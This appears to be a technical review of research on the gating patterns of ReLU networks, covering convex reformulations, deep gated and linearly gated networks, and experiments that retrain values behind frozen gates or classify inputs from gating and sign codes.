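The matrix $2D_i - I$ has 1 on its diagonal where the gate is on and −1 where it is off. The constraints therefore require every value vector to produce its own gates, as in a ReLU unit. Without them, this would be a GaLU network with every possible gate.

The second term comes from weight decay, a standard penalty on the squares of all the weights. A ReLU unit with hidden weights $w$ and output weight $\alpha$ affects the output only through $\alpha w$, apart from the sign of $\alpha$. Multiplying one and dividing the other by the same positive number leaves $\alpha w$ unchanged, and the penalty $\tfrac12(\|w\|^2 + \alpha^2)$ is smallest when $\|w\| = |\alpha|$, where it equals the length of $\alpha w$. The sum of squares becomes a sum of lengths, known as a group lasso, which tends to set whole vectors to zero.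 Solving the problem selects a few useful gates from the full list, and each nonzero vector becomes one hidden unit.

Pilanci and Ergen proved that this problem has the same optimal value as ordinary training with weight decay, provided the ReLU network has enough hidden units. The number needed is at most $m+1$. The problem is difficult to solve in full because there can be so many lists. Their number grows only polynomially with $m$ when the rank is fixed, but 1,000 inputs of rank 9, the size of a 3 × 3 image filter, can have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ lists. In practice one samples gate vectors at random and uses only their lists. Pilanci and Ergen report that this often gave better results than standard training. *Implicit Convex Regularizers of CNN Architectures* (2020) extends the method to convolutional networks with two ReLU layers. This requires separate vectors for combinations of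 first-layer and second-layer lists, with constraints at both layers.

Enforcing the constraints also takes a lot of computation. In *Fast Convex Optimization for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Mishkin, Sahiner and Pilanci (2022) studied the problem without them. Each list then needs only one vector, $w_i = w_i^+ - w_i^-$, and the problem is equivalent to training a GaLU network with weight decay. They proved that when there is no weight decay, removing the constraints doesn't change the optimal value for a suitable set of lists.

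The reason is that two ReLU units can imitate one GaLU unit on the training set. The GaLU unit that outputs $x_1$ when $x_2$ is positive gives 2 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C. So does

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2),$$

which gives 3 − 1, 1.5 − 1 and 0 − 0. Both ReLU units are on for A and B and off for C, as the constraints require. But the total length of the value vectors has grown from 1 to about 2.4, so with weight decay the imitation has a cost. Mishkin and colleagues bound this cost for a given dataset, and show that no single constant bounds the growth in length for all datasets.

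The imitation can also fail on new inputs such as (2, −1), where the GaLU unit outputs 0 and the pair of ReLU units outputs 1. So tying the gates to the values doesn't limit how well a wide network with one hidden layer can fit its training data, but the theorem doesn't establish which kind of network generalizes better or that ordinary training will find the best fit. On a synthetic classification problem that the convex solver always solved perfectly, four of ten runs of stochastic gradient descent got stuck at worse solutions.

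### Deep gated networks

Listing gates soon becomes impractical in deeper networks. Lakshminarayanan and Singh instead compute the gates with a second network. Their deep gated network, or DGN, consists of two networks with the same shape. The gate network, which they call the feature network, has weight matrices $U_l$ and ordinary ReLUs:

$$q_l = U_l\, z_{l-1}, \qquad z_l = \mathrm{ReLU}(q_l), \qquad z_0 = x .$$

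The value network has its own matrices $W_l$ and no ReLUs. Each of its units multiplies its weighted sum by the gate of the matching unit in the gate network:

$$h_l = G(q_l) \odot (W_l\, h_{l-1}), \qquad h_0 = x, \qquad f(x) = W_{L+1}\, h_L ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The path sum still holds, but the path features now depend only on the input and the gate network, and the path values only on the value network. The gate network affects $f(x)$ only through its gates.

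Gates frozen in advance can be hard, with $G(q) = \mathbf{1}[q > 0]$. Gradient descent can't train hard gates, so when the gates have to be learned, Lakshminarayanan and Singh use a sigmoid:

$$G(q) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta q}} .$$

With $\beta = 4$, as in their 2020 experiments, a pre-activation of 0.5 gives a gate of 0.88 and one of −0.5 gives 0.12. The gate now has a slope, so output errors can change the gate network's weights during training. But it also transmits more than one bit, because the value network can respond to how far open the gate is. Results with learned sigmoid gates therefore don't isolate the effect of on/off patterns.

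Lakshminarayanan and Singh get four training regimes by varying how the gate network is initialized and whether it is trained. In all four, the value weights are randomly initialized and trainable.

| Regime | Starting gate weights | Gate weights during training | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled learning | Random, independent of the value weights | Trained | Sigmoid |
| Fixed learned gates | Copied from a trained ReLU network | Frozen | Hard |
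| Fixed random gates, independent | Random, independent of the value weights | Frozen | Hard |
| Fixed random gates, dependent | Equal to the starting value weights | Frozen | Hard |

The regime with fixed learned gates tests how much of a trained network's ability survives in its gates, and it recovers most of the ordinary network's accuracy. Decoupled learning tests whether gates and values can be learned in separate networks at all. The table gives test accuracies in percent with the Adam optimizer, averaged over five runs:

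| Network and dataset | Random gates (independent) | Decoupled learning | Ordinary ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 96.0 | 98.2 | 98.1 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 64.9 | 69.5 | 72.4 |
| Convolutional with average pooling, CIFAR-10 | 67.1 | 77.1 | 80.3 |

Decoupled learning closes more than half of the gap between random gates and an ordinary network in all three cases. But on CIFAR-10 it stays about three points behind the ordinary network, despite having twice as many trainable weights. Sharing weights between gates and values may help generalization, or the sigmoid gates may hurt it. The experiment changes both at once, so it can't separate these explanations.

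### What training favours when gates are frozen

A network with frozen gates can usually fit its training data in many ways. Lippl, Abbott and Chung (2022), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Generalized Gated Linear Networks*, worked out which solution gradient descent approaches if training continues indefinitely. They make a frozen-gate ReLU network by taking an ordinary ReLU network, either untrained or partly trained, and fixing its gates for each input, so that training then changes only the values.

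The analysis covers classification with two classes and a loss such as cross-entropy, which keeps falling as correct answers become more confident. The weights then grow without limit, so the question is which direction they take. Lippl and colleagues assume that the loss goes to zero and that the direction settles. For a network with one hidden layer, let $\zeta_h$ be the output weight of unit $h$ times its hidden weight vector. The network's linear map for an input is the sum of $\zeta_h$ over the units that are on. The theory predicts that gradient descent approaches, up to an overall scale, the solution that minimizes

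$$\sum_h \|\zeta_h\|$$

while keeping every training example on the correct side of the decision boundary by a fixed margin.

This is the same sum of lengths as in Pilanci and Ergen's problem, but here the bias comes from gradient descent itself rather than an added penalty. A vector of length 0.01 adds 0.01 to a sum of lengths but only 0.0001 to a sum of squares. Units that don't help the margin therefore tend to end up with a value of zero. Switching the gate of such a unit doesn't change the linear map, so the decision boundary stays as straight as the data allow.

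To compare this prediction with real ReLU networks, Lippl and colleagues trained networks with 10 to 100 hidden units on up to 2,000 MNIST images to distinguish the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They also solved the predicted minimization directly, once with random gates and once with the gates the ReLU network had at the end of training. Each solution is a support vector machine, a classifier that finds the largest margin for a given size of its weights.

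With random gates, the accuracy of the predicted solution rose and fell with that of the matching ReLU network, but the two disagreed on a substantial share of individual images. Learned gates improved both accuracy and agreement. A support vector machine that used the ReLU network's hidden activations agreed with the network even more closely and was more accurate than the network. The gap between the learned-gate solution and the ReLU network grew with the number of hidden units.

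Some of this mismatch probably comes from the limited training time. Lippl and colleagues ran the same comparison on gated linear networks, whose units switch between several weight vectors according to fixed regions of the input. The theory applies exactly to these networks, yet after 3,200 training steps they still disagreed with the predicted solutions on more than 10% of the validation images. ReLU networks also learn their gates and values together, which the theory leaves out. Lippl and colleagues could not determine how much each cause contributes. They conclude that the theory captures a substantial part of a ReLU network's bias, which seems fair for small networks on this task.

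### Gates computed without nonlinearity

A deep gated network separates gates from values, but its gates are as hard to understand as those of any ReLU network, because a ReLU network computes them. In their 2021 paper, Lakshminarayanan and Singh removed the ReLUs from the gate network and called the result a deep linearly gated network, or DLGN:

$$q_l = U_l\, q_{l-1}, \quad q_0 = x, \qquad h_l = G(q_l) \odot (W_l\, h_{l-1}), \quad h_0 = x .$$

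The pre-activations are now $q_l = U_l \cdots U_1 x$, a linear function of the input at any depth. With hard gates, each unit is on in a half-space, the set of inputs on one side of a flat boundary. A path is active where all its gates are on, so the inputs that activate it form an intersection of half-spaces, one for each hidden layer. This intersection is always a single convex region in a DLGN, whereas the inputs that activate one path in a ReLU network can form several separate pieces. With four hidden layers of 128 units, the DLGN path's region has at most four flat sides, while an activation region can have up to 512.

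In the eight-path network, the second-layer pre-activations are $h_1 - h_2$ and $h_2 - h_1$. If we remove the ReLUs from the gate network and keep all the weights, these become $(x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_2$ and $-2x_2$. Unit $a$ is on when $x_2$ is positive, and $b$ is on when it is negative. The gates differ from the ReLU network's for some inputs, such as (−2, 1), where $a$ is now on. But both first-layer units are off for this input, so $a$ receives nothing and the output is still 0. The outputs are the same for every input, so this network does not need nonlinear gates.

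In a ReLU network, a path can be active from 0.5 to 1.5 and again from 2.5 to 3.5. No single path in a DLGN can do this, because its gates are active on half-lines, and half-lines can't intersect in two separate pieces. A DLGN could still cover the two intervals with two different paths. The restriction applies to each path, so the sum over many paths can still be complicated.

Lorik and colleagues compared the designs on CIFAR-10, using networks with five convolutional layers of 26 filters each. One version of the DLGN feeds a constant into the value network, so the image affects the output only through the gates.

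| Network | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 96.3 | 72.17 |
| DLGN | 85.3 | 73.2 |
| DLGN with constant value input | 84.9 | 72.2 |
| Deep linear network | 42.3 | 40.79 |

The deep linear network, which has no gates, has a test accuracy more than 30 points lower, and adding half-space gates closes that whole gap. The one-point lead over ReLU is less informative, because Lorik and colleagues don't report the variation between runs. The DLGN also fits the training images much less closely than the ReLU network does, so its similar test accuracy may partly reflect less overfitting in a small network.

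Learning the gates still matters. In a regression task with inputs on a circle, a ReLU network and a DLGN both reached a loss of 0.01 in about 200 passes through the data. A DLGN with frozen random gates needed more than 2,000 passes, and even after 8,000 its output still oscillated rapidly where the target varied slowly.

On residual networks, the DLGN fell behind. Lorik and colleagues report these test accuracies in percent:

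| Architecture and dataset | ReLU | DLGN |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 91 | 86 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 94 | 89 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 56.68 | 51.6 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 73 | 67 |

The 2021 paper reported that the DLGN achieves over 83.5% of the performance of the best standard networks, measured as a ratio of accuracies. In the worst case, the DLGN version of VGG-16 or ResNet-110 had 83.78% of the ordinary network's accuracy. If the ordinary network had 73% accuracy, the DLGN would have about 61%, a loss of 12 points. A ratio also makes weak models look better than they are. By the same measure, the deep linear network above has 57% of the ReLU network's accuracy.

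The deep gated network differs from the DLGN only in having ReLUs in its gate network, so comparing the two helps to show where the loss of accuracy comes from. In the 2021 experiments, the deep gated network trailed the ordinary network by about 3 points, and the DLGN trailed it by much more. Giving gates and values separate weights therefore reduces accuracy only a little, and most of the loss appears when the gates can no longer depend on one another. In a ReLU network, the condition for opening a later gate changes with the earlier gates. This dependence made no difference to the output of the eight-path network, but it seems to add several points of accuracy in large image classifiers.

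All the residual networks in Lorik and colleagues' comparison, with or without linear gates, reached 100% accuracy on the training images. Linear gates are so flexible enough to fit the training data, and the ReLU networks' advantage is that they generalize better to new images. Training settings better suited to the DLGN might narrow the gap.

The gap also limits what we can learn about ReLU networks from DLGNs. Lorik and colleagues call the DLGN a faithful surrogate because it has similar accuracy on small datasets and its kernels change in similar ways during training. That is reasonable for the five-layer network. For ResNet-110, an explanation based on the half-spaces can fully account for the DLGN and still leave out whatever makes the ReLU network more accurate.

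Depth helps even when the gates are linear. Lakshminarayanan and Singh replaced the deep linear gate network of VGG-16 with a separate single linear step for each layer's gates, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by about 6 points. They leave the reason for the drop open. This simpler network was still about 10 points more accurate than an ensemble of 16 ReLU networks with one convolutional layer each. Both systems had 16 layers' worth of gates, each computed in one linear step, but the simpler network's value network stacked them in sequence, so their similarities multiplied.

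### Gates chosen by hand

The later paper *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) examines which gates would make a separated network behave like a given ReLU network. Its gates switch whole groups of units and connections on or off, and they are part of the dataset, so the network doesn't have to compute them. Copying every gate at every moment of training would always match the ReLU network exactly but explain nothing, so the paper looks for the smallest number of distinct gating patterns that reproduces the ReLU network's learning.

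The classification task from the previous section has four examples. Their first two coordinates form an exclusive-or problem, in which no straight line separates the classes, and a third coordinate separates the classes by a margin of $2\Delta$. One set of gates gives each class its own pathway, and the other gives each example its own. Under certain assumptions about the data and the weights, the per-class gates learn faster when $\Delta$ is above $\sqrt{2/3}$, or about 0.82, and the per-example gates learn faster below that. The ReLU networks followed whichever set learned faster, so they switched to a nonlinear solution below this threshold, while the problem was still linearly separable.

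In another task, the network must output the properties of objects in three contexts. Some properties are the same in every context, and others apply in only one. The gated network that matches the ReLU network has context-dependent pathways that are each active in two of the three contexts, although an obvious design would have one shared pathway and one pathway for each context. Each of these context-dependent pathways also produces wrong answers, which the other pathways learn to cancel.

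## Do learned gates carry most of the task information?

Suppose we train a ReLU network, keep its gates, discard its values and train new values from scratch. If the new network is about as accurate as the old one, the gates must contain enough information to recover the old network's performance. Lakshminarayanan and Singh ran this experiment in 2020 and concluded that almost all the useful information in a trained ReLU network is in its gates. Their results support that conclusion much better for some networks than for others, and they don't show what the original values contributed.

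### Retraining the values behind frozen gates

The experiment compares two versions of the deep gated network from the previous section. In one, the frozen gates come from a trained ReLU network, and in the other they come from random weights. In both, Lakshminarayanan and Singh used hard gates, gave the value network new random weights and trained it on the labelled images.

The MNIST networks had four fully connected hidden layers of 128 units. The CIFAR-10 networks had four convolutional layers with 64, 64, 128 and 128 channels, followed by a fully connected layer of 256 units. They came in an unpooled version and a pooled version, which averages each channel over all positions before the fully connected layer. Every network reached nearly 100% accuracy on its training images, so the differences in test accuracy reflect how well the networks generalize. The optimizer was either plain stochastic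 gradient descent (SGD), with the best of three step sizes, or Adam with one fixed step size.

The table gives average test accuracies in percent over five runs. The last column gives the improvement of learned gates over random gates as a percentage of the ordinary network's improvement over random gates. For the pooled network with Adam, this is (79.68 − 67.09) / (80.32 − 67.09), or about 95%.

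| Network, dataset and optimizer | Random gates | Learned gates | Ordinary ReLU | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST, SGD | 95.85 | 97.10 | 97.85 | 63% |
| Fully connected, MNIST, Adam | 96.02 | 97.82 | 98.14 | 85% |
| Unpooled convolutional, CIFAR-10, SGD | 58.92 | 63.06 | 67.02 | 51% |
| Unpooled convolutional, CIFAR-10, Adam | 64.86 | 71.40 | 72.43 | 86% |
| Pooled convolutional, CIFAR-10, SGD | 67.36 | 78.52 | 78.90 | 97% |
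| Pooled convolutional, CIFAR-10, Adam | 67.09 | 79.68 | 80.32 | 95% |

It is fair to say that learned gates carry "almost all" of the task information in the pooled network. In the unpooled network trained with SGD, they recover only half of the gap, leaving accuracy four points short.

Variation between runs doesn't explain this difference. Lakshminarayanan and Singh report a spread for each average. If we shift all three averages in a row by their spreads to make the share as low or as high as possible, the share ranges from 35% to 66% for the unpooled network with SGD, and from 90% to 100% for the pooled network with Adam. They also took the best test accuracy from each run, which makes all the figures slightly optimistic.

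Both low shares come from SGD, but SGD can't be the whole explanation, because the pooled network recovers 97% with it. SGD may produce less informative gates in the unpooled networks, or it may be worse than Adam at finding good values behind fixed gates. If each row uses one optimizer throughout, as the table suggests, the experiment can't separate these explanations. Training new values with Adam behind gates learned with SGD, and with SGD behind gates learned with Adam, could separate them.

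Another possibility is that gates work best with the values they were trained with. On MNIST with SGD, a deep gated network that learned its gates and values together reached 97.86% accuracy, matching the ordinary network and exceeding the 97.10% for copied gates. However, this network used sigmoid gates, which can each pass on more than one bit, so the higher accuracy may not be due to learning the gates and values together.

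### The infinite-width kernel

Lakshminarayanan and Singh used the pooled network to study an open question about the neural tangent kernel. Earlier work had found that a kernel method based on an infinitely wide pooled network reaches 77.43% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about five or six points lower than comparable finite networks. Theory treats very wide networks as the simple case, but it was unclear why the finite networks did better.

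The paper attributes the advantage of finite networks over the kernel to gate learning. In an infinitely wide network, the gates barely change during training. A finite network with random gates scores 67.09%, below the kernel, while one with learned gates scores 79.68%, above it. Finite width alone therefore can't explain the advantage.

This argument is reasonable, but the same figures suggest a second effect. The kernel in effect uses infinitely many random gates, and it scores ten points higher than the finite network with random gates. On the scale of the table above, it recovers 78% of the gap without any learned gates. Learned gates may therefore help a small network partly by compensating for its few units. The comparison is rough because the finite network paired with the kernel in earlier work reached 83.30%, as Lakshminarayanan and Singh noted in 2021. That is three points more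 than their own ReLU network, so the two networks must have differed in design or training.

### Gates from six stages of training

If training gradually improves the gates, gates from later in training should be more useful than earlier ones. To test this, Lakshminarayanan and Singh trained the pooled network for 60 passes through the data and saved its weights after every ten. They then built six deep gated networks, each with the gates from one set of saved weights, and trained new values for them.

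Test accuracy rose at every stage, from 67.09% with random gates to 72% with gates from the tenth pass and 79.43% with gates from the sixtieth. The first ten passes contributed about five of the twelve points gained, and the later passes the other seven. The later gates also raised accuracy above the kernel's 77.43%.

This is stronger evidence than a single comparison of random and fully trained gates. All six value networks started from random weights and had the same training, so the steady improvement must come from the gates. Training therefore makes the gates more useful for the task, though this result doesn't show how gradient descent does it.

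### A constant input and shuffled gates

The value network in these experiments still receives the image, so it could learn from the pixels as well as from the gates. In 2021, Lakshminarayanan and Singh ruled this out by replacing its input with a constant 1, so that the image affects the output only by switching gates.

They also changed which layer of the value network receives which layer of gates. Four convolutional layers allow 24 orders, and they trained a separate network for each, keeping the order fixed during training and testing. They trained the gates and values together in these networks, and neither change significantly affected accuracy.

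Lakshminarayanan and colleagues repeated both tests in 2022 with frozen gates from trained networks, and included two much deeper networks. The test accuracies are in percent:

| Network and dataset | Ordinary ReLU | Learned gates, image as input | Learned gates, constant input | Shuffled gates, image as input | Shuffled gates, constant input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.5 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
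| Four-layer convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.4 | 79.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 79.3 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.6 | 93.5 | 93.4 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 93.9 | 93.5 | 93.5 |

For the two small networks, the shuffled figures are averages over the 23 changed orders, with one run of each. The reported spread was at most 0.3 points, so few orders can have scored far below the average. The test on VGG-16 and ResNet-110 was milder. Their blocks of layers have different numbers of channels, so the gates of one block don't fit another, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues only reversed the order within each block. In VGG-16 this moves the gates of ten of the thirteen convolutional layers and leaves those of the middle layer in each three-layer block in place.

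When the gates and values learned together from scratch, the small convolutional network reached 77.2% accuracy, about the same as in the earlier test of decoupled learning. A constant input gave 77.7%, shuffled gates gave 77.3%, and both changes together gave 77.8%, so neither change lowered accuracy beyond the drop from decoupled learning.

The constant-input test is the best evidence that gates are sufficient. In the MNIST network, the value network receives only 512 bits about each image, one for each hidden unit, and still classifies 98.6% of the test images correctly. It does not receive the sizes of the pre-activations, which an ordinary network passes from layer to layer.

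In a network without biases, the gates carry no information about an image's overall brightness, because an image and a brighter copy of it have the same gating pattern. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Deep Gated Networks*, use this to construct a dataset of two examples that no ordinary ReLU network without biases can memorize. The input $x$ has the label 1, and $2x$ has the label −1. Because the gates are the same, the output for $2x$ is always twice the output for $x$, so the two outputs can't have opposite signs. With a constant input to the value network, they would be identical. Losing brightness hardly matters for recognizing digits or animals, because their labels don't depend on it, but it would matter if the network had to estimate brightness.

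Even random gates carry a lot of information about an image, since each first-layer gate records which side of a random boundary the image lies on. High accuracy with a constant input therefore also doesn't prove that training put the information into the gates. The evidence that training matters comes from comparing learned gates with random ones. The 2022 tests of VGG-16 and ResNet-110 have no random-gate baseline, so we can't calculate how much of the gap between random gates and the full network their learned gates recover. A loss of 0.1 or 0.2 points is impressive in networks this deep, but it would be weaker evidence that training matters if random gates also did well.

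The shuffling result agrees with the neural path kernel, which doesn't depend on the order of the layers. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues use the result to argue against the usual view that a network builds more complex features layer by layer. They show the hidden outputs of three value networks that share one gate network. One takes the image as input, and the other two take a constant input, one of them with shuffled gates. The outputs look quite different. They conclude that researchers shouldn't look for visual meaning in the hidden layers of the value network.

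That seems right for the value network, but the argument doesn't extend to the whole system. The gate network still computes its layers in the original order, each from the previous layer's outputs, so it can still build features layer by layer. The shuffled value networks were also fully trained in their new order, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if we shuffled the gates of a network whose values were already trained.

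### What the original values were doing

Gates copied from a trained network can't classify inputs when combined with random values, because the outputs have no systematic relation to the labels until training supplies the labels again. The experiment therefore shows that learned gates are sufficient for relearning the task, but not that the original values contributed nothing to the trained network's performance.

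The same gates can support many different functions. Suppose we swap the output weights for the digits 3 and 8 in a digit classifier. The network now calls every image it used to classify as a 3 an 8, and vice versa, even though no hidden gate has changed. The gates may separate the two digits very well, but the output weights determine which label each one gets. The labels used in retraining determine which of these functions the network learns.

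Later gates in a ReLU network depend on earlier values, so the original values also helped produce the gates. To reproduce the gates for new images, Lakshminarayanan and Singh had to copy all the trained hidden weights into the gate network, which still uses them to compute the sizes of its signals. The new value network therefore replaces only the old values' direct contribution to the output, while their contribution to the later gates remains.

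Two parts of a network can also each be sufficient on their own, so showing that one is sufficient doesn't rule out the other. If we kept the outputs of the last hidden layer and retrained only the output weights, we would expect to recover nearly all of the accuracy. By the same reasoning we apply to the gates, those outputs would then contain almost all the useful information. The gate experiment is a harder test, because it discards the size of every signal and keeps only whether each unit was on.

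A more direct test of whether gates are special would be to keep the trained values, reset the gates and train them again. If that also recovered most of the accuracy, either half would be enough to rebuild the other. The closest result comes from *Deep Gated Networks*, which reports 56% test accuracy from training only the gates. This is presumably on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, because the paper's other dataset has only two classes. Gates can therefore learn a good part of the task even when the values aren't trained. But these gates were soft, so they could carry more information than a pattern of zeros and ones.

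Lakshminarayanan and Singh connect their results to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains a small sub-network that would have learned the task about as well if trained alone from its original starting weights. They argue that "the real lottery is in the gates", since new random weights can replace the original ones. However, the two procedures differ. A lottery ticket is one sub-network for all inputs, and its gates continue to change during training. In the gate experiment, each input has its own active sub-network, and the gates have already been trained.

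### Random gates and the opposite hypothesis

With random gates that are never trained, a pooled network still reaches 67% on CIFAR-10, and the fully connected network reaches 96% on MNIST. Only the values are trained in these networks, so training the values must account for a large part of their performance.

According to Lakshminarayanan and Singh, another version of Fiat and colleagues' paper tests the hypothesis that ReLU networks are effective mainly because training improves the values (the linear part) rather than the gates. As in the GaLU experiments described earlier, ReLU networks with one hidden layer were only marginally ahead on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. To close the remaining gap, Fiat and colleagues proposed an algorithm that searches at random for better gates and swaps them in. This is itself a way of learning gates, so they accepted that better gates can help.

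In terms of accuracy, the MNIST results fit Fiat and colleagues' hypothesis. Guessing gives about 10%, training the values behind random gates raises this to 96%, and learning the gates as well adds only two points. But with Adam, random gates more than double the number of errors, from 1.86% of the test images in the ordinary network to 3.98%. Copied gates bring the error down to 2.18%. The published results for Fashion-MNIST also favour the hypothesis, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

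On CIFAR-10, random gates lower test accuracy by 8 points in the unpooled network and by 12 or 13 in the pooled one. Lakshminarayanan and Singh cite this drop in reply to the hypothesis. It shows that learning the gates matters for generalization on this dataset. All these networks fit their training images almost perfectly, so lack of capacity doesn't explain the drop. Training only the values still raises the pooled network's accuracy from 10% to 67%.

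A theorem by Fiat and colleagues suggests why random gates might be good enough for some datasets. Suppose the inputs form very tight clusters, and the label in each cluster is its own linear function of the input. A random gate's boundary is then unlikely to cut through a cluster, so all the inputs in a cluster have the same gating pattern. If there are enough random gates, the clusters' patterns are linearly independent, and some choice of values computes the right linear function in every cluster. The number of units needed depends on the number of clusters, not the number of examples. New inputs from the same clusters also get accurate outputs.

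The theorem's conditions are too strict for any set of images to meet. For ten clusters with random centres in 784 dimensions, and a 10% chance of failure at each step of the proof, it requires about 3,000 units and clusters whose radius is about a ten-millionth of the length of an input. The idea may still explain part of the difference between the datasets, since handwritten versions of a digit resemble one another much more than photographs of dogs do. When images of one class are spread widely and overlap with other classes, the position of the boundaries should matter more.

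Part of the dispute also comes from the order in which we assign credit. For the pooled network, training the values behind random gates adds 57 points to the 10% from guessing, and learning the gates as well adds about 13. Training the gates alone gives 56%, so if we count the gates first, they add 46 points and the values add about 24. Whichever part we count first gets most of the credit, as with the split between coordinates and gates for the inputs A and B. These figures are only rough because the 56% may come from a different architecture.

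## Reading and disturbing the gates of trained networks

Retraining values behind frozen gates tests whether the gates are enough to relearn a task, but it replaces half of the network. In other experiments, researchers keep the trained weights. They either try to predict the label from the gates, or disturb the gates or the sizes of the signals and measure how much accuracy drops.

### Gating patterns as binary codes

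In *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks*, Srivastava, Masci and colleagues (2014) used a string of zeros and ones to record which units in a trained network's last hidden layer were on for each MNIST test image. They plotted the strings in two dimensions, with similar strings close together, and found ten clusters, one for each digit. Strings from the same layer of an untrained network showed no structure.

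They then classified each test image with a nearest-neighbour classifier, by a vote among the training images with the most similar strings. For a ReLU network, this classifier made 158 errors on 10,000 test images, while the network itself made 161. The gates also settled early in training. In the first passes through the data, units switched for up to 20% of the images on average from one pass to the next, but this fell below 5% after about three passes.

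On harder images, the strings lost more information. Srivastava and colleagues used maxout networks for these tests, in which each unit passes on the largest of several sums and the string records which sum won. The table gives test errors in percent:

| Dataset | Network | Nearest neighbours, unit outputs | Nearest neighbours, binary strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.94 | 9.63 | 11.36 |
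| CIFAR-100 | 34.49 | 37.54 | 43.63 |

The last two columns use the same kind of classifier with and without the sizes of the outputs. Discarding the sizes lowers accuracy by about 2 points on CIFAR-10 and 6 on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, the better of two networks left the correct class out of its top five guesses for 13.5% of images, compared with 20.4% for classification from its strings. The gap was wider for the weaker network, so Srivastava and colleagues expected it to close as networks improved.

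*Neural networks behave as hash encoders* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2021) compares gating patterns to hash codes, the short strings that databases use to look up items. A good hash code gives different items different strings and similar items similar strings. If $n$ inputs have $m$ distinct patterns, the share of redundant inputs is $(n-m)/n$. This share was close to zero in almost all the trained networks, but also in an untrained network on MNIST, so having a unique pattern for each image is no evidence of learning. Training mainly improved how well the patterns grouped images by class.

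The grouping also improved with depth. In networks with five hidden layers of 40 units trained on CIFAR-10, the first layer gave almost every image its own pattern, but these patterns classified images poorly. Patterns in later layers repeated more often and classified better, and those in the last layer alone did about as well as those in all five together. *DNNs as Layers of Cooperating Classifiers* (2020), which counts the distinct patterns in each layer, reports that units become class-specific abruptly at some depth.

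He and colleagues also tried random inputs drawn from a ball of radius 1, and more than 80% were redundant. They attributed this to larger regions far from the training data, but the biases may have determined most of the gates because the inputs were so small. Almost all points in a 784-dimensional ball of radius 1 have a length close to 1, while an MNIST image has a length of about 9.

### Nearest neighbours in the sign code

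Göring and colleagues extended this work to smooth activation functions. The output of a ReLU, SiLU, GELU or tanh unit is positive exactly when its pre-activation is positive, so one can write it as a sign, +1 or −1, times a magnitude. They count an output of zero as −1, so a ReLU network's sign code is its gating pattern.

Their classifier uses only the signs of the last hidden layer. It measures the distance between two images by counting the positions where their signs differ, then takes a vote among the 15 nearest training images. They trained 540 models, covering three architectures, four activation functions, three image datasets, five training-set sizes and three random starts. All the models were large for their tasks; the plain fully connected networks, for example, had six layers of 1,024 units. Across all 540 models, the sign classifier's accuracy was close to the model's own.

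This doesn't hold for small networks. On CIFAR-10, the sign classifier was much less accurate than the model in narrow or shallow networks, and came within 3 points of it only when both width and depth were large. Even then, the gap can vary. In a check on house-number images from the SVHN dataset, a network with eight layers of 256 units scored 81.7%, and the sign classifier, using votes from ten neighbours, scored 80.9%. With 1,024 units per layer, the scores were 82.6% and 78.0%.

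Two classifiers with equal accuracy can also make their errors on different images. And the last hidden layer is a favourable place to look, since training arranges it so that the output layer can separate the classes. But Göring and colleagues ruled out one trivial explanation, that the outputs for each class had already collapsed to nearly a single point. Assigning each image to the nearest class average gave at most about 70% accuracy in networks that reached about 80%.

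They did not run Srivastava and colleagues' comparison with nearest neighbours on the full outputs, or try a classifier that uses only magnitudes. Such a classifier would have an unfair advantage in a ReLU network, because ReLU outputs are never negative. The magnitudes are therefore the outputs themselves, and they contain the whole sign code, since a magnitude of zero means that the unit is off. SiLU magnitudes also reveal some signs, because negative outputs never go below about −0.28 and any larger magnitude must belong to a positive output. Only tanh, which treats positive and negative inputs symmetrically, would allow a clean test of signs against magnitudes.

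In the vision transformers, the code consists of the signs of the last block's output. This output is a running sum with no activation function applied, so its signs aren't gates. Göring and colleagues tested only image classifiers. In *Bag of Dims*, Nalagatla also studies the signs of transformer hidden states, but in seven models for language, images and audio, and argues that the signs encode meaning and the magnitudes encode confidence.

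### Flipping signs and replacing magnitudes

A code can predict the label even if the network doesn't use it. To test whether networks rely on the code, Göring and colleagues disturbed signs and magnitudes separately in plain networks trained on SVHN and in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, with each of the four activation functions.

They disturbed the signs by negating the outputs of randomly chosen units in every hidden layer and letting the errors spread. With 20% of the units negated, all eight networks fell to about 10% accuracy, which is chance.

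To disturb the magnitudes, they first ran the network normally and stored every sign. They then ran it again, replaced the magnitudes with the absolute values of random draws from a standard normal distribution, and enforced the stored signs in every layer. The table gives the results when they replaced every magnitude:

| Network | Result |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18, all four activation functions | 93–95% accuracy |
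| Plain, tanh | Loss of about 2 points |
| Plain, SiLU | Loss of about 32 points |
| Plain, GELU | Loss of about 34 points |
| Plain, ReLU | Loss of about 36 points |

Göring and colleagues conclude that networks are robust to changes in magnitude but not to changes in sign. It is hard to call a network robust to changes in magnitude when they cause a loss of 36 points, although flipping signs causes a much larger loss.

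The comparison is also uneven, because sign errors can spread from layer to layer, while the stored signs prevent most of the damage from magnitude errors. When all the magnitudes in a plain network are random, the last hidden layer contains the stored signs multiplied by new random magnitudes, so replacing the magnitudes in that layer alone would give the same result.

Göring and colleagues deliberately kept magnitude errors from spreading, since they would flip later signs and mix the two effects. This design suits the question of what the output layer needs once the signs are known. In a working network, however, the magnitudes in one layer also help set the signs in the next. The experiment leaves out this role, so it can't establish that magnitudes matter less to the computation as a whole.

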